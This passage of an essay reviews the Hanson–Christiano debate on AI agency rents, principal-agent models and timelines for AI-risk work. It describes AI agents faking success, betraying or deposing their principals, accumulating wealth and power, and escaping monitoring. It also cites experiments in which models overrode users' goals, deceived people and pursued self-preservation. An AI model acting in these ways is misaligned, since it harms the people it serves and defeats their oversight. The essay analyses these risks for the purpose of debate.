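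But this agent has only two choices, and the principal knows both of them. Suppose it could also fake a success at a cost of 2. Faking would earn it 25 − 2 = 23, while honest work earns it 10 on average, so it would fake, and the principal would pay 25 for a worthless project. A smarter agent is more likely to discover such a trick, and a principal who understands less is less likely to foresee it. This is close to Christiano's first scenario, in which the measure improves but what people wanted does not.

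Economists do study agreements that fail to cover every possibility, which they call incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, proposes this work as a framework for giving AI systems the right goals. That framework fits the faked success better than the bonus model does, because the whole problem there comes from an action that nobody thought to rule out.

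### Christiano's answer: ordinary rents are enough

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenarios required extremely large rents, and he said no. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group. Humans have never had a rival of this kind, and they could lose badly if the two sides later came into conflict. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

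On this view, people might be wealthier with AI than without it and still lose most of their influence over the future. The damage comes after the agent has done its work and been paid, a period that a model of the contract doesn't cover. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent that buys a gun with its wages and shoots its employer. This is very bad for the employer, but economists would not count it as an agency rent.

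Carlier and Davidson nonetheless called Hanson's original reading reasonable, because Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while", which suggests that they later get poorer. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, had understood the first scenario in the same way. He objected that since the Industrial Revolution people have relied on more and more measures and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better.

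Christiano's answer also moves him closer to a fear that Hanson had set aside, that AIs might earn, save and eventually own most capital. Hanson accepted that this might happen, but called it a well-known concern and different from Christiano's.

In the worked example, the agent gains 10 and the principal 60, so the agent receives only a seventh of the total gain, and doubling the project does not change that share. But if the agent saves everything while the principal spends nine tenths of its gain, the agent saves 10 and the principal 6, and the agent owns more than 60 percent of the new wealth. A modest rent could therefore become a dominant share of wealth if AI systems saved much more than people do, or invested better.

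AI systems would also have to be able to keep what they earned. Carlier and Davidson noted that a system may have no way to carry anything forward if its users switch it off after each task. Hanson told them that slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence, and that the owners of AI could do the same. But an AI's rent could also be computing power to use for its own purposes, or influence over the people who rely on it. Hanson and Christiano agreed that if AI systems got rich, it would be from rents, so their remaining disagreement is largely about how big these rents would be and whether the systems could accumulate them.

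### Armstrong's deposed kings

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Several real child monarchs were overthrown. Richard III, who was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too.

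Armstrong argued that economists mostly study places with strong institutions, where courts enforce contracts and an agent who steals too much goes to prison. If the agent in the worked example could take all the proceeds of the project and escape punishment, it would expect to gain 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, seven times what it earns honestly. So the modest rents in economic models depend on someone being able to stop such theft. Armstrong did not think we could count on institutions to detect and punish betrayal by powerful AI.

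A commenter objected that a list of deposed child rulers suffers from selection bias, because it leaves out those whose ministers served them well. To learn whether a wide gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, we would need to know whether advisers overthrow child rulers more often than adult ones. Equal rates would be some evidence for Hanson. Armstrong answered that he had used child rulers because Hanson did, and that he wanted to show a kind of failure that economists rarely model. The commenter agreed that overthrowing a ruler does not fit economists' models well.

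The objection is right that the list doesn't show how the average child monarch fared. But another reader thought the average was the wrong measure, because one powerful system turning against people might be enough for a disaster. If each of 100 such systems had an independent 1 percent chance of turning against people, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Good average service would not make up for the damage if it were permanent.

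Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement. They thought people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement, so people would be able to control any systems that were in wide use. One reader doubted this, because people might accept small betrayals from systems that were so useful, or might see no betrayal until the systems were strong enough to get away with it.

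### How much the economic models cover

Hanson's remark that models assume perfectly rational agents is weaker evidence that intelligence does no harm than it sounds. If every agent in a model is perfectly rational, the model cannot show what happens as agents become smarter. Most models also assume a perfectly rational principal, but modeling the child monarch requires a rational agent and a much less rational principal.

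Carlier and Davidson searched for such models and consulted several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that nothing prevents economists from writing more, but that the questions they usually ask call for a limited agent. Research on exploitation, for instance, tends to be about a capable firm that profits from an individual's mistakes.

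Hanson had made a stronger claim in another discussion on LessWrong. He wrote that models with a less rational principal and a perfectly rational agent existed, and that they showed no huge increase in rents. A reader asked which models he meant, and Hanson supplied Google Scholar searches and links to three papers. The reader replied that in all three papers, the principal was either perfectly rational or limited in the same way as the agent.

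Carlier and Davidson also warned that results in this field depend heavily on the exact assumptions, so findings about one kind of contract may not apply to another. They expected opaque and complicated tasks to raise AI agents' rents, and competition between easily copied systems to lower them. They concluded that existing research offers little evidence for or against Christiano's scenarios, though new models could help estimate the rents.

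They reached a similar conclusion about the older fear of a single system that pursues a badly chosen goal. The danger comes from an action that the principal does not know about. They borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model of this problem is easy to write and its conclusion is immediate, which may be why economists pay it little attention. That lack of attention is therefore not evidence that such a disaster cannot happen.

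Hanson objected in a comment to their claim that he saw the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. He said he had only put the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different. Other comments in the thread, probably also Hanson's, compared the complaints about fragile models to a stock criticism that people could make of any theory, and noted that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents could do. If this caused a big share of real agency problems, economists would have good reason to model it. A simple model can still be useful, as supply and demand is.

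This is a fair reply to anyone who would throw out the economics, but it does not fix the problem with Hanson's claim about intelligence. He needed models with a wide gap between principal and agent to support that claim, and he had none. His case therefore rests on experience with real agents, where the gap has never been as wide as the one Christiano had in mind. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for strange past situations that resemble the one they feared. They suggested military security, because guards have sometimes killed the leaders they were protecting.

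### Evidence from AI agents

Hanson's framework has become more popular now that companies sell AI agents that browse the internet and carry out long tasks. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies the economic theory of agency and agency law to these systems in *Governing AI Agents* (2026).

The first experiments used simpler tasks. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin-Men*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an online shopping task in which the model's interests conflicted with those of the person it was shopping for. Both models overrode the person's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the experimenters changed who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. This is one of the few results that bear on Hanson's claim about intelligence, but it gives little support to either side, because GPT-4, the more capable model, also acted against its principal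 but responded less to the gaps in information that create agency rents.

Later work has found more serious conflicts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals their operators had not given them, such as self-preservation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) covers similar evidence of agents that secretly pursue their own aims. It uses the term "agency loss" for the resulting gap between what the principal intended and what the system did.

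These findings support the premise of Christiano's second scenario, that training can produce systems with goals of their own. They also weaken one possible defence of AI agents, that a machine has no interests and so nothing to gain from cheating. Hanson did not use that defence, since he treated AIs like any other agents, with interests that differ from their principals'. His main premise was that losses grow only in proportion to benefits. Testing it would require tracking the ratio of the harm AI agents do to the value of their work as models become more capable.

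## When should work on AI risk begin? From the 2017 posts to the AI Impacts conversation

Someone who rejects foom and expects AI agents to serve people fairly well still has to decide when to start preparing for advanced AI. Hanson took up this question on his blog in August 2017, when work on AI risk had grown into what he called an industry. He argued that foom was still the main reason for society as a whole to worry so early.

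Hanson compared AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet people mostly keep them under control. They rely on law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving each action or understanding each motive. Founders have good reason to keep control of their organisations, so outsiders rarely need to study how they do it. But in a foom, a system stronger than the rest of the world combined could ignore courts and rivals, so people would have to get its design right beforehand.

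Hanson acknowledged one other motive for starting early, the wish to keep all future generations, human or not, under the control of the present one. He thought this would be very hard and perhaps not worth doing, since every generation so far has lost control to the next.

Some people told Hanson privately that they worried about AI without expecting foom. He replied that autumn in *An Outside View of AI Control*, which imagines a mostly peaceful world without foom or ems where software does almost every job. Most of this software would have narrow tasks, and the main dangers would be that it did them badly or that an enemy took it over. Software that pursued the wrong goal very effectively would be a danger mainly in broad jobs such as investment, management, law and government. Even there, Hanson expected the harm to fall on the people involved. Customers who let an AI choose their dates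 might be matched badly, and investors who let one manage their firm might lose their money.

He also gave the example of citizens who let an AI tell the police whom to jail. A "local" failure like this could be large, because citizens cannot leave a country as easily as customers leave a dating service. Hanson acknowledged that local problems grow as people coordinate on larger scales, and he made an exception for weapons. He thought an AI economy might double every month, which would put people at risk unless they had allies who could keep up.

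He suggested two better uses for the money. People could save it until they understood the problem, or spend it on improving general institutions, for example through futarchy, his proposal that voters choose a government's goals and betting markets determine its policies. The case for saving is much stronger if the wait is long. At a return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century but only 1.6-fold in ten years. Hanson thought AI without ems was several centuries away.

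### Wei Dai's reasons for urgency

Wei Dai had drafted a reply in August 2017 but did not post it on LessWrong until early 2019. It lists four reasons to work urgently on AI's values even if no single system takes over:

- Property rights may not protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than they are.
- Giving an AI the right values probably makes it more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems lack them, safer ones may never catch up.
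- AI systems may take over the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people.
- Much smarter systems could change what people believe and value, and people might have no trustworthy AI to defend them.

Hanson answered that a real problem can still be worth leaving until later. He thought solving it would depend mostly on the total resources people devoted to it, not on how long they spent. With enough warning, they could make one large effort with better tools and more money.

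Several readers doubted that research works this way. One said that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project grows only with the logarithm of the number of programmers, though separate teams looking for a single breakthrough might do better. Wei Dai added that a researcher who stops working today does not create an extra researcher later. He argued that money saved now would go to a field that will probably have plenty by then but still lack skilled people.

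Another reader used Hanson's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The reader supposed that foom and a gradual arrival were equally likely, and that a gradual arrival would attract ten times the funding once people saw it coming. Early money should then go to preparing for foom, because nobody would have time to fund that later. To reject this, Hanson would have to say that foom is too unlikely to matter, not just less likely than a gradual arrival, or that nobody can do useful work on it in advance.

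Hanson doubted that early work would help. Wei Dai thought that safe AI might require answers to hard philosophical problems, and that finding them could take a century even if people started at once. Hanson expected much more progress once engineers had real systems to examine and vary.

They also disagreed about how soon that would be. Wei Dai quoted Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35 percent chance within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. Wei Dai did not defend the numbers and knew of no really good argument that AI would arrive within a few decades.

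### The conversation of September 2019

On 5 September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts asked Hanson whether people should put significant effort into reducing AI risk. He said that AI would deserve a great deal of effort at some point, but probably not yet.

Bergal raised the case for field-building, which means training researchers and developing shared knowledge before anyone needs them. Hanson asked her to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They would have known too little to achieve much, and any field they founded would have been centuries early. He thought people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

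This comparison is persuasive only if advanced AI is about as far off now as nuclear weapons were in the year 1000. Bergal described safety research that assumes AI might arrive within 20 years and resemble existing machine learning. Hanson did not object to such work on that assumption, but he thought it unlikely to be true. Bergal (2019) later wrote that Hanson's long timelines probably explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

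Hanson also distinguished solving problems from thinking about what problems might arise. Engineers designing a nuclear plant can study accidents that have never happened because they can look at the plant's design and ask which pipe might burst. Hanson doubted that anyone could do the same with an abstract description of AI. He accepted that some dangers need action in advance, such as weapons that rival countries would be better off agreeing not to build, but he thought such cases were rare.

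### Why Hanson expected a century or more

Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. AI researchers usually said about 50 years, but he thought their answers were inconsistent. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates about twice as far in the future as when it asked when computers could do nearly everything. Hanson thought these dates should be close together, because employers would soon use any machine that could do the work more cheaply.

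He explained the inconsistency with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think abstractly about a distant event, they trust simple theories and overlook messy details. For example, someone may be sure they will have a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week.

Hanson therefore preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years. If the answer is a tenth of the way to human ability, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. The question makes researchers think about particular obstacles, but the projection assumes that the pace will stay the same. Hanson said he would trust it only while the problems, tools and incentives stayed similar.

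He saw no sign that they had changed. By his count, earlier waves of excitement about automation and AI came in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, each with demonstrations that impressed people as much as AlphaGo did. He was also unconvinced by forecasts that extrapolate computing power. Computers had long ago passed the estimated power of a cockroach's brain, but no machine could do everything a cockroach does to survive.

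### Prestige, attention and false alarms

Hanson told Bergal and Long that a few people should always be watching a distant problem, if only to say when it becomes urgent. He thought ten or a dozen might be enough for AI, and a hundred probably would be.

He could justify a hundred partly because he thought academics mainly choose topics that let them show how impressive they are, and neglect useful topics that do not. This view applies the account of hidden motives from *The Elephant in the Brain* to research on AI. AI risk had led to new ideas in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and might produce new kinds of theorem, so it could be a good academic topic whether or not the research made AI safer.

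Hanson was similarly suspicious of his opponents' motives. He complained that once people worried about AI had funding, they stopped answering their most careful critics but rushed to respond when someone famous made an offhand remark at a conference. He had told Wei Dai that researchers in most fields ask for more money, so outsiders should not simply believe them. Wei Dai replied that Christiano could earn more in another job and was spending his own money on other people's safety research. Even if researchers chose the topic for prestige, that would not show whether their results are useful or premature.

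Hanson was more concerned about public attention than about the number of researchers. He thought AI risk took up far too much of the time people spend thinking seriously about the future. He wanted them to explore many scenarios, roughly in proportion to their likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He imagined a twenty-chapter book with only one chapter about AI.

Hanson also feared that early warnings would make people ignore later ones. Enthusiasts for space colonisation had said for 50 years that its time had come, and people had learned to dismiss them. He thought AI risk had the same problem because its hundred experts had 100,000 fans who exaggerated their warnings. Computer security experts could give measured warnings without such exaggeration, though he admitted that most firms ignored those warnings too.

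### The automation study

To tell when the time for action had come, Hanson suggested tracking how many jobs machines were taking over. That December, Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, and Hanson looked for signs of a change in American jobs in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019). They used O*NET, a database of American occupations in which people rate how automated each job is from one to five. With 1,505 such reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019, they tested which of 251 other job features predicted the ratings.

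| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which jobs are more automated? | Pay, employment and two expert measures of vulnerability accounted for about 15 percent of the variation; the 25 best job features accounted for about 55 percent |
| Did the best predictors change? | No; they still fitted traditional kinds of automation |
| Did reported automation rise? | No significant change on average |
| Did the jobs themselves change? | They became more suitable for automation, by enough to raise it by about a third of a standard deviation |
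| Did pay or employment fall where automation rose? | No |

The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Scholl and Hanson found no evidence yet of an automation revolution, though they said one might have begun without noticeably affecting such data. They also thought their results suggested that workers would have little to fear if one came.

Hanson described a serious weakness in the data in his blog post *Automation*. If people's standards rose over the 20 years, a job could become much more automated and still get the same score, so the study might have missed a large increase in automation. The study also averaged fewer than two reports per job over the whole period, so it provides little information about how any particular job changed. The ratings also do not separate AI from other machinery.

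The conclusion that workers have little to fear goes further than the evidence. If no revolution occurred in the period the data cover, they can show only what happened to workers during ordinary automation. When a journal published a shorter version in 2020, Hanson acknowledged in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that narrow groups, such as jobs that use robots, might see effects. In May 2025 he added a note that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference.

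### How readers responded

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers of the interview agreed with Hanson about foom but still thought he was wrong to wait. One agreed with almost everything he said, including that AI did not look close from the outside and that a hundred people was a reasonable number. But they thought that very capable agents could do much more harm than Hanson expected, and that AI might come soon, judging by the research itself.

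Other readers asked what would change Hanson's mind about timelines. One asked how much larger a share of the world economy AI research would have to be before earlier booms stopped being a useful guide. Hanson gave no threshold, but said an unusually large share would be noteworthy. He suggested tracking progress by the share of world income spent on computer hardware and software, and the share of useful tasks that computers do. Another reader pointed out that error rates on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, had fallen by more than 10 percentage points in four years. Hanson replied that the fall looked less unusual relative to the computing power and other resources behind it.

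His complaint about attention got a friendlier response. A reader noted that *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, gives only about a quarter of one of its eight chapters to AI. Readers were less sure about Hanson's fear that false alarms would make people dismiss later warnings, and two of them wanted research on whether this happens.

### Hanson's position since 2019

Hanson restated his case in June 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, and asked why so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios but still thought work on AI risk was urgent. He expected people to notice and replace an AI that stopped doing its job, such as one that scheduled taxis badly. He did not see why an AI taking over a firm or an army should worry outsiders more than a coup by people. He thought competition between AI systems would limit the harm, people would have AI advisers, and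 liability insurance would cover accidents.

The essay does not fully answer Wei Dai's list. AI advisers protect people only if the advisers are loyal, and Wei Dai worried that loyal systems might be too expensive to compete. Insurance works only if somebody can pay for the damage, which is plausible for a car crash but not for an army that escapes control.

By March 2023 ChatGPT had made many more people afraid of AI, and some wanted governments to slow it down. Hanson (2023) opposed this in *AI risk, again*. Judging by earlier economic transitions, he expected the next one to last about a decade, which he thought would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal problems. A LessWrong reader objected that three past transitions are too few to predict the length of a fourth. Hanson also feared that regulation would stop progress altogether, as he believed it had kept nuclear power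 from reaching much of its potential. That April he again presented foom as the central fear in *What are reasonable AI fears*, and a LessWrong reader replied that many people who feared AI expected a gradual takeoff.

In a later podcast debate, Hanson still thought human-level AI might take a century, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent. He reached this figure by listing about seven things that would all have to happen. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. His opponent objected that they are not independent, because an AI that improves very fast is also more likely to escape monitoring. If, for example, the first two have a 50 percent chance each, and the other five are each 90 percent likely once those two happen, the chance of all seven is 0.5^2 × 0.9^5, or about 15 percent.

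### Capabilities and jobs in late 2026

Hanson's long timeline looks much less likely than it did in 2019. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, now believes that about ten people with AI could do most of what its staff of about 35 did under him. He stands by this claim in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), although many friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counts a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's signs of faster progress, but also notes that AI still struggles to run a business and gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

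AI companies' revenue has also grown unusually fast, which bears on Hanson's suggestion to watch spending on computers. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 800 percent in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would multiply it by 81. Even if that growth does not continue, the pace has changed, and Hanson's projection assumed a steady one. The post puts the burden of proof on people who expect very long timelines, though it acknowledges that some expert surveys still place a transformation of the economy many decades away.

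In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2034, and a 75 percent chance by 2045. This is easier to achieve than human-level AI because it excludes physical work. But if AI reaches that level by 2034, people who started building a safety field in 2019 will have had 15 years, and the comparison with the year 1000 was badly wrong.

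Hanson's preferred measure, the number of jobs automated, has moved much less. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers. But Furman cites their work when he warns of difficult problems in certain pockets of the labour market. An average across all jobs could easily miss such problems. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, people who build AI expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, while people who study labour markets do not.

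The gap between what AI can do and what employers use it for also weakens Hanson's case against the researchers' 50-year estimates. Employers need time to reorganise work, and some jobs require official approval before a machine can do them, so the researchers may have been right to give a later date for job losses, which Hanson had treated as a sign of confusion.

This delay also makes job losses a poor warning signal. Alexander thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass the best human experts in most fields before employers finish adopting systems of ordinary human ability. If so, anyone who waits for employment figures to change before starting work on AI risk will start after the most dangerous systems exist.
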